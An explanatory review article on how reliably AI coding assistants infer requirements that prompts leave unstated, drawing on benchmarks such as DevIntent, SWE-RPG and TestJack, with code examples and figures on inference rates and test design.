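# Unstated requirements in AI-written code: how reliably coding assistants infer them and how to test for the ones they miss

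## What an unstated requirement is

An unstated requirement is something software must do, or must not do, that the request for it does not mention. A coding assistant is a language model that writes or changes code on request. The person asking describes the software in ordinary language, and the description always leaves things out. For example, it may list the commands a program should accept but not say what should happen when a file is damaged. If the assistant neither infers the missing requirement nor asks about it, it gets the requirement wrong, and the program may still run and pass its tests.

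In *Maybe benchmarks should be broken?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, Jonathan Gabor (2026) described asking GPT-5 mini, one of OpenAI's smaller models, to write a minimal clone of git, the program most developers use to record successive versions of their files. The clone passed a set of simple tests that the model could not see, but Gabor found four problems. Two clearly broke the written instructions, and one looked like a defensible design choice. The fourth was that the clone let users commit and modify files outside the repository (the project folder and its history). This is a serious fault, but nothing in the instructions had ruled it out.

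Gabor then tried a stronger model, GPT-5.2-codex, at a high reasoning setting. It did better on average, but 75% of its runs allowed the same escape. Gabor mentions only "a couple" of runs, though a figure of 75% requires at least four. If three runs out of four allowed the escape, an exact 95% confidence interval for the true rate is about 19% to 99%. The case is good evidence that a capable model can make this mistake more than once, but there were too few runs to estimate how often.

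### Requirements, underspecification and assumptions

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines a requirement as a "need or expectation that is stated, generally implied or obligatory". The EU railway agency ERA's glossary entry *Requirement* takes this wording from a 2024 standard. "Generally implied" means that, by custom or common practice, the organisation and those it deals with take the expectation for granted. Under this definition, a rule can bind a developer even if nobody wrote it into the request.

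A request that omits such rules is underspecified. *What Prompts Don't Say* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2025) defines underspecification as the omission of essential requirements from a prompt, so that "multiple valid but inconsistent behaviors remain possible". "Valid" here means compatible with the words of the prompt. For example, a git clone that refuses outside files and one that accepts them both fit Gabor's instructions, but no program can do both. Every prompt also leaves out the names of most variables, but these usually aren't essential requirements because nobody minds what the names are.

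Underspecification is a property of the prompt. Wu (2026), in *AssumptionMiner*, looks at the code that comes back, and calls a choice in it an implicit assumption if it meets three conditions:

1. The prompt does not state it.
2. The code behaves as if it were true.
3. At least one alternative would also satisfy the prompt but would produce meaningfully different code.

Wu counts two versions as meaningfully different when their observable behavior differs on at least one input that the prompt does not exclude. Gabor's case meets all three conditions. The instructions did not mention outside paths, the code accepted them, and a version that rejected them would have followed the instructions equally well. The two versions behave differently on an input such as `../notes.txt`, which points to a file one folder above the repository.

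Short programs contain such assumptions as well. One of Wu's examples is a seven-line function written for the request to find two numbers in a list that add up to a target. It returns the numbers' positions instead of the numbers themselves, and it returns an empty list when no pair exists, where another programmer might have raised an error. Wu also lists the choice of a fast method that uses extra memory over a slow one that does not. The two methods can return identical answers, so this choice fits the definition only if running time and memory use count as observable behaviour. Across Wu's 180 deliberately ambiguous tasks, every piece of code contained at least two implicit assumptions, with an average of 3.8.

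An implicit assumption becomes an error only when it conflicts with something the requester needs. Returning positions, for example, is right if the caller wants positions. That is why Gabor could accept one unprompted design choice in the git clone and object to another.

### Where the missing information can be found

How much to blame an assistant for a wrong assumption depends on where it could have found the right one. Some requirements are general practice, and a competent developer would meet them without being told. The check missing from the git clone takes two lines of Python, the `if` and the `raise` below.

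```python
def add_file(repo, name):
    path = (repo / name).resolve()
    if not path.is_relative_to(repo.resolve()):
        raise ValueError("outside the repository")
    store(path.read_bytes())
```

An assistant that leaves out a requirement of general practice has failed, because it needed only the common knowledge of programmers to infer it. It is hard to show that a rule is common knowledge, but the evidence for this one is good. Git's manual explains that `git apply`, which applies a prepared set of changes, by default rejects changes outside the working area "as a mistake (or a mischief)". Where git allows such changes at all, the user must switch off the check with `--unsafe-paths`. But experienced people had missed the requirement too. *"git apply" safety* (Hamano, 2015) proposed the check about ten years after git first appeared. A reader of Gabor's post also argued that a reasonable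 developer might leave the check for a later version, especially without knowing what the clone was for. What general practice requires of software therefore depends partly on its purpose, and a prompt that leaves out the purpose makes the requirement harder to infer.

General practice sometimes supplies only part of an unstated requirement, and the agent has to find the rest in its environment. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested agents in simulated environments on everyday requests, most of them unrelated to programming. One request was to delete old documents to free up space. Anyone would agree that files without a backup should be kept, but the agent has to check which files those are. The best of 16 models met every criterion in 48.3% of 205 scenarios. This figure doesn't estimate performance on ordinary requests, because the researchers kept only scenarios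 that at least one leading model had failed. They also required that an agent be able to discover the hidden constraint by exploring, and this condition applies to code too.

In software the place to explore is the project itself. Suppose that someone asks for a function that deletes a customer, and that the project already contains this:

```python
def delete_order(order):
    order.deleted_at = now()
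    order.save()
```

If every other delete function in a project marks a record as deleted but keeps it, a new function that erases the customer's record breaks a requirement recorded in the project's code. The assistant could not have inferred this requirement from general knowledge alone, because many systems do erase records. It has failed if it had access to the files and they contained enough evidence. If it received only the one-line request, the fault lies with whoever withheld the files.

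Researchers have begun to score this skill separately. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) presents SWE-RPG, a set of tasks in existing repositories with reference answers for the requirements that the original requests left implicit. It grades clarification, planning and coding as separate stages, which distinguishes an agent that misunderstood the task from one that understood it but wrote bad code. Projects also have expectations about how code is written and tested, and a newcomer can learn much of this by reading the existing files. On 18 real tasks from two large open-source repositories, METR's *Research Update* (2025) found that agents of early 2025 often wrote working code that was hard to use as it stood because of problems with test coverage, formatting or general quality.

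Other requirements exist only in the head of the person asking. A shop owner requests a 10% discount on orders over $100:

```python
def discount(goods, shipping):
    if goods > 100:        # or goods + shipping > 100?
        return 0.10 * goods
    return 0
```

Both readings are sensible business rules, and if no project document mentions the point, no one, however skilled, can tell which one the owner means. ISO's vocabulary allows for this case. According to a note in the 2015 standard ISO 9000, which ERA also reproduces, satisfying a customer may depend on an expectation that is "neither stated nor generally implied or obligatory".

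When only the requester knows a requirement, guessing it correctly is a matter of luck, so the guess doesn't show how well the assistant infers requirements. An evaluator can still judge how the assistant dealt with the gap. Wu, citing earlier work by Stoica and colleagues, names two sound responses: ask the user, or state the assumption so that the user can correct it. *SWE-Clar* (2026), a benchmark on whether agents clarify a client's incomplete requirements before building new software, separates the conversation from the coding. Once the conversation is over, the coding agent is instructed to choose something reasonable for any remaining detail and not to "invent additional mandatory rules".

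The same requirement can be recorded in different places. If the shop owner's discount rule is in a design document inside the repository, it is recorded in the project, and an assistant that ignores the document is at fault. An evaluator therefore has to know what the assistant could read before deciding which requirements it should have met.

### How tests score an assistant's code

A coding agent is a coding assistant that also reads files, runs commands and works through many steps by itself. Researchers compare agents on benchmarks, which are fixed collections of tasks with a set way of scoring the answers. They usually report a pass rate, the share of attempts that succeed. For code, scoring mostly means running tests, which are short programs that execute the new code and compare its behaviour with what is expected. A stated test checks behaviour that is explicitly stated in the prompt.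 A hidden test is one the assistant cannot see, which suits unstated requirements because a visible test would reveal them.

Many current coding benchmarks are based on SWE-bench, released in 2023. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that each task comes from a real issue, typically a bug report or feature request, that the developers of one of 12 open-source Python projects had already resolved. The model receives the text of the issue and the repository as it stood before the fix. Two sets of hidden tests then score its change. Tests in the first set fail on the old code and pass once the issue is resolved. Tests in the second set pass on the old code and should still pass after the change, so they catch damage to unrelated functions. The model must pass every test in both sets. People who report a bug rarely add that the rest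 of the program should keep working, so the benchmark has always tested at least one unstated requirement.

SWE-bench Verified is a subset of 500 tasks that software engineers had screened for unfair tests and vague descriptions. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026, after auditing 138 tasks that one of its models did not solve consistently and finding serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4%. In 18.8% of the 138, the tests checked functions that the description did not mention. Models had also seen some of the solutions in training. One task required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly ask for, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it remembered the parameter from the project's release notes. A model can therefore pass a hidden test by remembering a requirement rather than inferring it.

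Tests can also check too little. Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *TestJack*, describe a well-formed task as three nested sets of behaviour:

B(tests) ⊆ B(prompt) ⊆ B(reference solution)

The tests check only part of what the prompt requires, so code can pass them and still miss a requirement. (The exceptions include 18.8% of audited tasks in SWE-bench Verified, whose tests check behaviour that the description doesn't mention.) The reference solution does everything the prompt requires, but it also includes some of its author's own choices. To find missed requirements, Yao and colleagues had one model write new tests from the prompt, kept only those that the reference solution passed, and had a second model confirm that the prompt required the tested behaviour. Of 4,487 attempts by leading models that had passed the original tests on five benchmarks, 34.4% failed at least one of the new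 ones.

That share covers only requirements that the prompt stated or clearly entailed, so it doesn't measure how often assistants miss unstated ones. Where a prompt only hinted at a behaviour, the researchers blamed the prompt. In one task, the reference solution accepted output files with a colon in their names, but many attempts did not. Because the prompt was unclear about this, the researchers recorded a defect in the task and did not fault the attempts.

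### What "reliably" means

If an assistant rejects outside paths in one run, that shows it can do so, but not that it does so reliably. Reliability requires a high inference rate, which is the share of runs in which the code meets a requirement that the prompt left out. The rate must also stay high when someone repeats the request, rewords it or sends it to the next version of the model. How high it must be depends on how much harm a failure would do. In their experiments, Yang and colleagues counted a model as able to guess an unstated requirement only if its outputs met the requirement at least 98% of the time. The models met that threshold in 41.1% of cases.

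In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency across repeated runs of a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. Consistency is 1 when every run has the same outcome and 0 when half succeed. In Gabor's case, a quarter of the runs blocked the escape, so consistency on that single requirement is 0.25. An assistant that never blocked it would score 1, so high consistency is useful only when the success rate is also high. Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They found low consistency in all of them, even with deliberate randomness switched off where the settings allowed it. Their tasks were general research and customer service, so the result applies to coding only by analogy.

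In the same experiments, the researchers gave each model five paraphrases of every task and compared its success on them with its success on the original wording. Sensitivity to rewording differed widely between models, and the newest ones had improved modestly. Yang and colleagues instead varied which other requirements the prompt listed. When the prompt omitted a requirement, success on it varied more than twice as much from prompt to prompt as when the prompt stated it. A team that adds an unrelated instruction can therefore disturb behaviour that nobody had thought to write down.

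Updating the model carries the same risk, even if the prompt stays the same. When Yang and colleagues compared successive versions of GPT-4o and Llama 3, 5.9% of unstated requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy, almost double the share for stated ones. One GPT-4o version was 48% less likely to produce skimmable text than the version released three months earlier. These models are old, and their tasks were explaining code, giving travel advice and describing products, so the percentages are weak evidence about current coding agents. But any model can regress this way, because when its developer changes its defaults, the prompt contains no instruction to preserve an unstated requirement.

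## How often models supply what a short prompt leaves out

How often a model supplies an omitted requirement depends mostly on what the requester omitted. In one set of experiments, deleting requirements from programming problems lowered one model's success rate by 2 percentage points on one benchmark and 41 on another. The small losses mostly come from prompts that still convey the deleted requirement in another form, such as a worked example.

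### A baseline from 2025

Yang and colleagues based their 41.1% figure on 60 plausible requirements, 20 for each of three tasks. They took some from prompts that developers had published, had a model brainstorm others, and derived the rest from smaller models' mistakes.

Each prompt included 10 of a task's 20 requirements. The researchers rotated the selection, so each requirement appeared in half of the prompts. Each requirement had a validator, an automatic check of whether an output met it. Some validators were short Python scripts, and others were instructions to a second language model. A human reviewer agreed with 95.6% of a sample of 1,095 verdicts.

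The 41.1% is the share of cases (combinations of a model, a prompt and an omitted requirement) that reached the 98% threshold, so a requirement that 97% of outputs met counts the same as one that no output met. This share can differ widely from the average success rate. When Yang and colleagues repeated the experiment on health advice and lesson planning, models met omitted requirements 59.5% of the time on average but reached the 98% threshold in only 25.1% of cases.

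How often models met an omitted requirement depended heavily on its type. On the three original tasks, models reached the threshold for 70.7% of omitted requirements about format, such as opening with a summary, but for only 39.9% of those about content. The rate was 53.2% for requirements that apply to every output and 22.9% for conditional ones, such as warning about weather that could affect a traveller's plans. The 22.9% figure is inflated because the validators counted an output as a success whenever the condition did not arise. Much of what people leave out of requests for code is also conditional, such as what to do if a file is damaged or a list is empty.

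Models did best on requirements taken from developers' own prompts, reaching the threshold for 65.2% of them. Developers had evidently written down many things the models would have done anyway. Models reached the threshold for 21.5% of the requirements derived from their mistakes. This low rate is unsurprising because the researchers had found those requirements by looking for failures.

Conflicting requirements might cause some of the variation in success between prompts, since a prompt that asks for brevity makes a full explanation less likely. Yang and colleagues therefore removed the conflicting requirements and measured again. The standard deviation across prompts fell to 0.8 percentage points for stated requirements but stayed above 7 for omitted ones. Regressions after model updates also appeared in the two extra tasks, where 4.3% of omitted requirements lost more than 20% in accuracy,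 compared with 2.3% of stated ones.

The main experiment used old models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and o3-mini) and included no coding tasks, so it is better evidence of which kinds of requirement models tend to miss than of how often a current coding assistant misses them.

### The Intent Violation Rate

Haing, Vidra and Setty (2026), in *DevIntent*, measured omitted requirements in code itself. They started from 49 problems in HumanEval+, a version of the HumanEval benchmark with more thorough tests. HumanEval has 164 short Python problems, each requiring a single self-contained function.

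For each problem, the researchers wrote a complete prompt, sometimes adding detail to the original. They then deleted constraints by hand to make a shortened prompt and wrote a hidden test for each deleted constraint. Each problem has up to three hidden tests and one stated test, which checks what the shortened prompt still asks for.

The researchers audited the benchmark for leakage by checking that a solution could pass each stated test using only the shortened prompt. Nine problems failed. In some, the stated test required an output format that the prompt did not mention, and in others it also checked a hidden constraint. The researchers then ran HumanEval+'s reference solutions against all the tests and found two more faulty problems, one of which had the wrong median as its expected answer. After they corrected all 11, every reference solution passed every test.

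Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 each wrote five solutions per problem. (The description of the method has the models see the stated test as well, but the published template contains only the shortened prompt.) The Intent Violation Rate for a problem is:

IVR = (solutions that pass the stated test but fail at least one hidden test) ÷ (solutions that pass the stated test)

The overall rate is the mean over all problems for which at least one solution passed the stated test.

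| | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Solutions passing the stated test | 94.3% | 92.7% |
| Intent Violation Rate | 54.5% | 63.5% |
| 95% confidence interval | 40.4–68.1% | 50.0–76.5% |
| Problems counted | 47 | 46 |
| Problems where every passing solution violated a hidden constraint | 25 | 27 |
| Problems where none did | 20 | 15 |

The confidence intervals overlap, so the result does not show that either model is better. The published totals imply that Sonnet 4.6 inferred about 66% of the omitted requirements and GPT-4.1 about 63%. The violation rate is higher than the share of requirements missed because a solution counts as a violation if it fails any one of its hidden tests, so the rate tends to rise with the number of tests.

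For nearly every problem, either all of the passing solutions violated a hidden constraint or none did. Haing and colleagues conclude that the violations are systematic rather than random. The pattern across the benchmark supports this, but for any single problem, five violations in five solutions are compatible with a true violation rate as low as 48%.

The per-problem results also show that the two models mostly failed on the same problems. Of the 45 problems that count for both, both models always violated a constraint on 25 and never violated one on 15. Such close agreement between models from two companies may be due to the problems themselves.

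### What the hidden tests expected

Four problems that Haing and colleagues set out in detail show how different the causes can be. HumanEval/34 asked for "the unique elements in a list". The deleted constraint was that the result must be in ascending order. Both of these lines return each value once:

```python
list(dict.fromkeys([-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]))   # [-2, 0, 5, 3]
sorted(set([-2, 0, 5, 3, 5, 0, 3]))           # [-2, 0, 3, 5]
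```

The first keeps the original order and the second sorts. Both pass the stated test, whose input is already in order, but only the second passes the hidden one. Every solution that passed the stated test failed the hidden test. Yet keeping the original order is a good choice, and it is the better one for something like a list of visitors by time of arrival. There was no surrounding project to consult, so only the requester could have said which was right.

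The short prompt for HumanEval/88 requested a sorted copy of a list of non-negative integers. The complete prompt specified ascending order if the sum of the first and last elements is odd, and descending order if it is even. No programming convention suggests this rule. All ten solutions sorted the list in the usual way and failed.

The shortened prompt for HumanEval/161 was to swap the case of each letter and leave other characters unchanged. It omitted the rule that a string with no letters should be reversed, so that `1234` becomes `4321`. Nobody could infer this rule, and an assistant that follows the shortened prompt closely will return `1234` and fail the test every time. The deletion therefore steers readers towards a wrong interpretation, which Haing and colleagues had intended to avoid.

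HumanEval/25 has the same hidden rule as HumanEval/34, ascending order, but both models met it in all five solutions. The function had to return the prime factors of a number, and the usual method tries the smallest divisors first:

```python
def solution(n):
    factors, d = [], 2
    while n > 1:
        while n % d == 0:
            factors.append(d)
            n //= d
        d += 1
    return factors
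```

The factors come out in ascending order even if the programmer never thought about order, so passing this hidden test is not evidence that a model inferred what the requester wanted.

The Intent Violation Rate thus counts both rules the model failed to infer and rules it lacked the information to infer. The reference solutions show that correct code can pass the hidden tests, but their writers knew the complete rules, so the solutions don't show that anyone could have inferred those rules from the shortened prompt. Excluding only HumanEval/34, 88 and 161 lowers the rate to 51.4% for Sonnet 4.6 and 60.9% for GPT-4.1. How much further it would fall depends on how many of the other hidden rules only the requester could have known.

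Yao and colleagues faced the same difficulty in their audit of larger benchmarks, and they treated an implicit requirement as inferable if no more than half of the models skipped it. Two models are too few for this rule, but under it the 25 problems on which both always failed would clearly not count against either model. The rule's weakness is that if most models skip something a competent developer would do, such as the path check in Gabor's git clone, the requirement is classed as not inferable and no model is faulted for missing it.

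DevIntent's main conclusion holds despite these objections. A developer who has an unstated rule in mind and relies only on the stated test will often accept code that breaks the rule, whoever is to blame. But the figures of 54.5% and 63.5% don't measure how often assistants fail to infer what a competent developer would have inferred.

### When a shorter prompt does little harm

Removing a requirement from a prompt does not always make the code worse. In *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026), Akli, Cordy and colleagues used GPT-5-mini to delete one constraint from each problem in two benchmarks, then gave ten models both the complete and the shortened prompts. On average, the pass rate fell by 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval but only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming contest problems.

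The difference comes largely from how much information each prompt repeats. A HumanEval problem is a function header with a short description. A contest problem has a long description, a list of constraints, the input and output format, and several worked samples, and these parts overlap a good deal.

For example, one contest problem asks for the smallest possible sum of *n* distinct positive integers, no two of which add up to *k*. The shortened prompt omits "distinct positive". Read literally, it has no answer, because negative numbers can make the sum as low as one likes. But both requirements can still be inferred from the sample cases, one of which gives 3 as the answer for *n* = 2 and *k* = 6. That sum is 1 + 2, so the integers must be positive, and they must be distinct because otherwise 1 + 1 would give a smaller sum.

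Function names also give models information about what the code should do. Claude Sonnet 4 solved 96.3% of HumanEval problems when Akli and colleagues paraphrased the descriptions but kept the function names, and 89.0% when they changed the names as well. Part of this drop may come from memorization, since HumanEval is public and models may have seen it in training. In DevIntent every function is called `solution`, so the models couldn't get any clues from the names.

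In *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, Richter and Papadakis (2026) compared complete and shortened prompts on a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. They also included a third benchmark, MBPP+, which has 378 Python problems simple enough for beginners.

| Study | Model | Benchmark | Complete prompt | Shortened prompt | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Akli and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | HumanEval | 95.7% | 86.0% | −9.7 |
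| Akli and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4 | LiveCodeBench | 51.1% | 49.6% | −1.5 |
| Akli and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | HumanEval | 96.3% | 86.6% | −9.7 |
| Akli and colleagues | GPT-5-mini | LiveCodeBench | 52.5% | 48.5% | −4.0 |
| Richter and Papadakis | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | HumanEval+ | 92.9% | 87.9% | −5.0 |
| Richter and Papadakis | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | LiveCodeBench | 30.8% | 28.5% | −2.3 |
| Richter and Papadakis | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | MBPP+ | 79.7% | 39.1% | −40.6 |

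The two studies used different selections of LiveCodeBench problems and different deletions, so only the changes within a row are comparable. Richter and Papadakis attribute the small losses on HumanEval+ and LiveCodeBench to the sample inputs and outputs in those prompts, which partly make up for the missing text. On MBPP+ the success rate fell by half. An earlier study, *More Than a Score* (Zi, Menon and Guha, 2025), added detail to minimal prompts for older models. Explicit input and output formats, the handling of edge cases, and a breakdown of the task into steps helped most.

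Leaving something out can even improve the code, as the title of Akli and colleagues' study claims. With one constraint deleted, Claude Sonnet 4 failed 69 LiveCodeBench problems that it had solved with the full prompt, but it also solved 54 that it had failed. The researchers examined those 54 by hand and concluded that the constraint, when present, had led the model to read the program's input in the wrong format in 21 cases. In another 19, it had led the model towards a memorised method that did not fit the problem.

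In one such problem, the task is to find the length of the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network. The trip must use every road twice, except those on the longest path through the network, which it uses once, so the answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the length of that path. When the prompt included a line giving the maximum road length as 10⁹, the generated code subtracted the longest single road instead and returned 14 instead of 11. Without that line in the prompt, the generated code used the right method.

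These gains are weak evidence for leaving requirements out. Akli and colleagues describe their study as exploratory, and because each prompt got only one answer, some of the changes may be due to chance. Removing a constraint improved results for at least two models and worsened them for none on only 14 of the 1,055 LiveCodeBench problems. Most of the deletions that helped several models removed a limit on the size of the input or its values. Such limits help a programmer choose a method, but they don't usually determine what the program should do with a given input. A prompt can often omit them, but it needs to state a rule such as "sort the result" or show it in an example.

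### The same wrong choice every time

A model that lacks information often writes programs that all behave the same way, so developers can't rely on differences between attempts to warn them that something is missing. Richter and Papadakis sampled up to 25 programs per task from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran them on the same inputs. On the shortened MBPP+ prompts, all 25 programs behaved identically in 59.5% of tasks, and none of the 25 was correct in 52.4% of tasks.

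Given ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory versions of MBPP+ prompts, three models produced the same wrong behaviour in every attempt on 23% to 55% of tasks, depending on the model and the type of flaw. With the original prompts the figure was roughly 10%, and some of those prompts were also unclear. One asks for the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently returned the largest number, but the tests required the largest integer, so a list whose only numbers are 3 and 4.5 should give 3.

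This helps explain DevIntent's all-or-nothing pattern. A model usually fills a given gap the same way each time, and that choice either matches the hidden rule or doesn't. Agreement between several attempts is therefore poor evidence that the code does what the requester wanted.

### Newer models and whole projects

Most measurements of newer models use larger tasks, where it is harder to separate the effects of omissions in the prompt from other causes of failure. These models still miss requirements that the prompt states or entails. Yao and colleagues ran extra tests on passing attempts by models including Claude Opus 4.6 to 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and 5.6. The tests rejected 7.6% of these attempts on SWE-bench Verified and 43.5% on DeepSWE, a set of longer tasks written from scratch. A low score on a short prompt may therefore be due in large part to difficulties that a complete prompt would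 not remove.

*ICAE-Bench* (Peng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents short requests for 480 entire projects in 12 programming languages. The requests averaged 276 tokens (words or parts of words) and were condensed from requirements documents averaging 6,764. The agents could ask a simulated user up to 16 questions, which a second model answered from a record of the omitted requirements. In this setup, Claude Opus 4.8 passed 38.2% of the test cases and GPT-5.5 passed 37.2%.

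These figures don't measure how often agents inferred requirements, because an agent could learn a requirement by asking and could then still fail to build it. Missing information also wasn't the only obstacle. On a subset of 50 smaller projects, the complete document gave the best results for only four of the six models. The form of the information also mattered. When Peng and colleagues put example tests in the project folder as files the agent could run, GLM-5.1 passed 61.8% of test cases, up from 37.4%, although the agent could have obtained the same examples by asking.

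## Requirements that have to be read out of an existing codebase

A coding agent that changes an existing program can read the program's files, so it has to guess less than a model that sees only a prompt. The hard part is finding the relevant files and working out what they imply.

A bug in OpenRefine, an open-source program for cleaning up tables of data, is a good example. When someone imported a TSV file (a table with tabs between its columns), OpenRefine removed spaces at the start and end of values even if the user had switched trimming off. The fix adds two lines:

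```java
TsvParserSettings settings = ...;
settings.setIgnoreLeadingWhitespaces(false);
settings.setIgnoreTrailingWhitespaces(false);
```

The same part of the program also imports CSV files, which have commas between their columns. The bug report concerned only TSV, and *SWE-RPG* (Zhou, Chong and colleagues, 2026) records as an implicit requirement that CSV import must not change. An agent might violate this requirement by changing the trimming for every format at once.

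### What the files can reveal

The OpenRefine requirement concerns the scope of a change. An agent should normally leave alone any behaviour that the request doesn't mention, because users may depend on it. *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?* (Goel, Steenhoek and Hu, 2026) measured how often agents change more than they need to. The researchers took 7,660 successful patches (sets of line changes) that 18 models had written for benchmark tasks, undid each block of changed lines separately, and counted the block as unneeded if the tests still passed. On SWE-bench Verified, on average 11% of the code blocks in an agent's patch were unneeded, compared with about 14% in patches by the projects' own developers.

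A stricter check put the agents 4.5 percentage points behind the developers, but it favoured the developers because it used their patches as the standard. So agents up to the GPT-6 generation don't seem to overreach much more than people do. But of the unneeded blocks of code that Goel and colleagues probed, 89% changed how the program behaves, for example by hiding an error on inputs that the tests did not try.

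Existing code can also reveal an interface contract, meaning what other parts of the program may expect of a function. *Knowledge-Centric Automated Issue Resolution* (2026), a survey of research on agents that fix reported issues, notes that a patch can look right locally and still break the code that calls it. Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Pass Rate Tell the Whole Story?*, give an example from Django, a framework for building websites. Its `lock()` function should return `False` if another program has already locked the file:

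```python
try:
    fcntl.flock(fd, flags)
    return True
except BlockingIOError:
    return False
```

An agent wrote `except OSError` instead. `OSError` covers many other faults, so the function would also return `False` after a serious failure, and its callers would no longer see the error.

Sometimes the code shows what a value means. Jinja, a tool for filling in text templates, has several filters that pick one element from a list, such as `first`, `last` and `max`. He, Zhang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Acquiring and Verifying Repository Norms for Coding Agents* that these filters all return a special "undefined" value if the list is empty. By contrast, `sum` normally returns zero for an empty list, and `join` returns an empty string. A new filter that picks an element should return the undefined value for an empty list, but an agent that had looked only at `sum` would draw the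 wrong conclusion.

A project's history can contain warnings that its current files lack. Yu and colleagues describe a Django bug that produced duplicate results in database queries. Developers first added a call to `distinct()`, and the patch passed all the tests, but they later withdrew it because it did not work properly with PostgreSQL. The bug stayed open for almost ten years until they settled on a different method. When Yu and colleagues gave the issue to an agent running Gemini 3 Pro, it also used `distinct()` and passed every test in SWE-bench. An agent that had searched the history might have found the withdrawn patch.

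However, an assistant can't find every requirement by reading the codebase. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) describes patches that follow the prompt, match the local style and pass the tests, but break a policy that isn't written in the repository and that only a subject expert would recognise.

### How SWE-RPG measures missed requirements

Zhou and colleagues grade clarification, planning and coding separately in SWE-RPG, a benchmark of 163 tasks (113 bug fixes and 50 new features) from 31 Python and Java repositories. The requests average 301 words, much longer than the prompts in DevIntent, but still leave an average of 4.53 points implicit.

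To decide what kinds of points to look for, the researchers interviewed ten experienced engineers from large technology companies. They asked what the engineers need to know before starting work, what they usually have to find out, and which omissions most often lead to wrong code. They derived six categories from the answers. Only the CSV question in the table comes from the benchmark, and the others are illustrations.

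| Category | Example of a question | Average points per task |
|---|---|---|
| Functional intent | Should the fix change CSV import too? | 1.21 |
| Business semantics | Does a cancelled order count as a sale? | 0.60 |
| Technical context | Which database versions must this support? | 0.72 |
| Interfaces and protocols | Does the function raise an error or return one? | 0.99 |
| Code structure and naming | Which module should contain the new function? | 0.47 |
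| Data-structure semantics | Does an empty field mean zero or unknown? | 0.54 |

For each task, GPT-5.4 examined the issue, the repository and the merged pull request (the change the project's developers had accepted), then wrote questions and reference answers about whatever the issue had left out. A separate validation step compared each answer with the repository and the developers' patch, and two of the researchers independently reviewed every answer that remained. The researchers began with more than 2,000 pairs of issues and fixes and discarded most of them, usually because the task was unsuitable, the software would not run or the tests were unstable.

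They tested three agent programs: Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode. Each ran with six language models (Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Terra, DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM-5.2, MiniMax M3 and Kimi K3) and attempted every task twice, for a total of 5,868 runs. On average, 31.5% of runs resolved the issue. The best combination, OpenCode with Kimi K3, resolved 49.7%, and the worst, Codex with MiniMax M3, resolved 17.8%.

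Another model, GPT-5.6 Sol, then compared the record of each failed run with the reference answers and assigned the failure to one stage.

| Stage of failure | Share of all runs, from the lowest to the highest combination |
|---|---|
| Understanding the requirements | 24.5–46.0% |
| Planning | 5.5–17.8% |
| Writing the code | 7.4–37.4% |

Missed requirements were the largest cause of failure for most combinations. Together with planning errors, they caused 46.7% of all runs to fail, which is about two thirds of the failures.

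The judge also used the record to decide whether the agent had taken each implicit point into account. All three agents did best on intent and scope. Codex covered only 42.0% of the points about code structure and naming and 41.9% of those about the meaning of data. Claude Code's weakest category was structure and naming, at 54.2%.

### What the SWE-RPG figures depend on

A merged patch shows what the developers chose, but they might have chosen differently. *SWE-sweep* (2026), a benchmark on finding and fixing bugs, contains examples of such arbitrary choices. In one pull request, the new tests call `_r_quote`, a helper function that the developer happened to write for that fix. In another, the tests require a version number to have exactly two parts, although a fix that returned all three parts of 2.18.1 would be just as correct. OpenAI found similar faults in the tests of widely used coding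 benchmarks.

Zhou and colleagues required evidence for every reference answer, but that evidence could include the developers' patch and the discussion around it, which the agent never saw. Some of the "missed requirements" may therefore have been known only to the developers. The risk is greatest for structure and naming, where two answers are often equally good. It is small in the OpenRefine case, because a careful developer would leave CSV import alone anyway. A human baseline would help separate requirements the agent could have inferred from those it couldn't, but SWE-RPG doesn't have one.

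The method of assigning failures is also biased towards the requirement stage, because when an agent departs from the reference at several stages, the judge attributes the failure to the earliest one. If an agent overlooks a naming convention and later writes an infinite loop, the run counts as a requirement failure, although following the convention would not have made it succeed. The published coverage figures combine successful and failed runs, so they don't show whether agents that noticed more of the implicit points solved more tasks.

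The judge seems fairly accurate. It agreed with people on 46 of 50 failed runs (95% confidence interval about 81% to 98%) and on 48 of 50 decisions about coverage. But these checks show only that the judge applied the reference answers correctly, not whether the reference answers were arbitrary.

Coverage may also depend on how much an agent writes about what it is doing, because the judge assessed the record of the run, not the patch. OpenCode covered only 43.8% of the points about where to make a change, compared with 79.7% for Claude Code, yet it resolved slightly more issues (33.0% against 32.8%). This suggests that an agent can lose marks if it edits the right file without discussing it.

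Finally, the study dates from August 2026 and includes no model from the GPT-6 generation, so the strongest models of late 2026 may do better. The 24.5–46.0% range is reasonable evidence that missed requirements are a common problem for agents working in large repositories, but it probably overestimates how many failures reading the files more carefully would have prevented.

### Agents mostly copy the nearest code

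A controlled experiment on naming and structure had very different results. Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026) built a small web application for managing tasks and projects for *Precedent or Intent?*, and asked agents to add a function that returns a single task. They tested six choices where both options work equally well, such as naming a field `project_id` or `projectId`, or sending an identifier as a number or as text. The agents were Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol.

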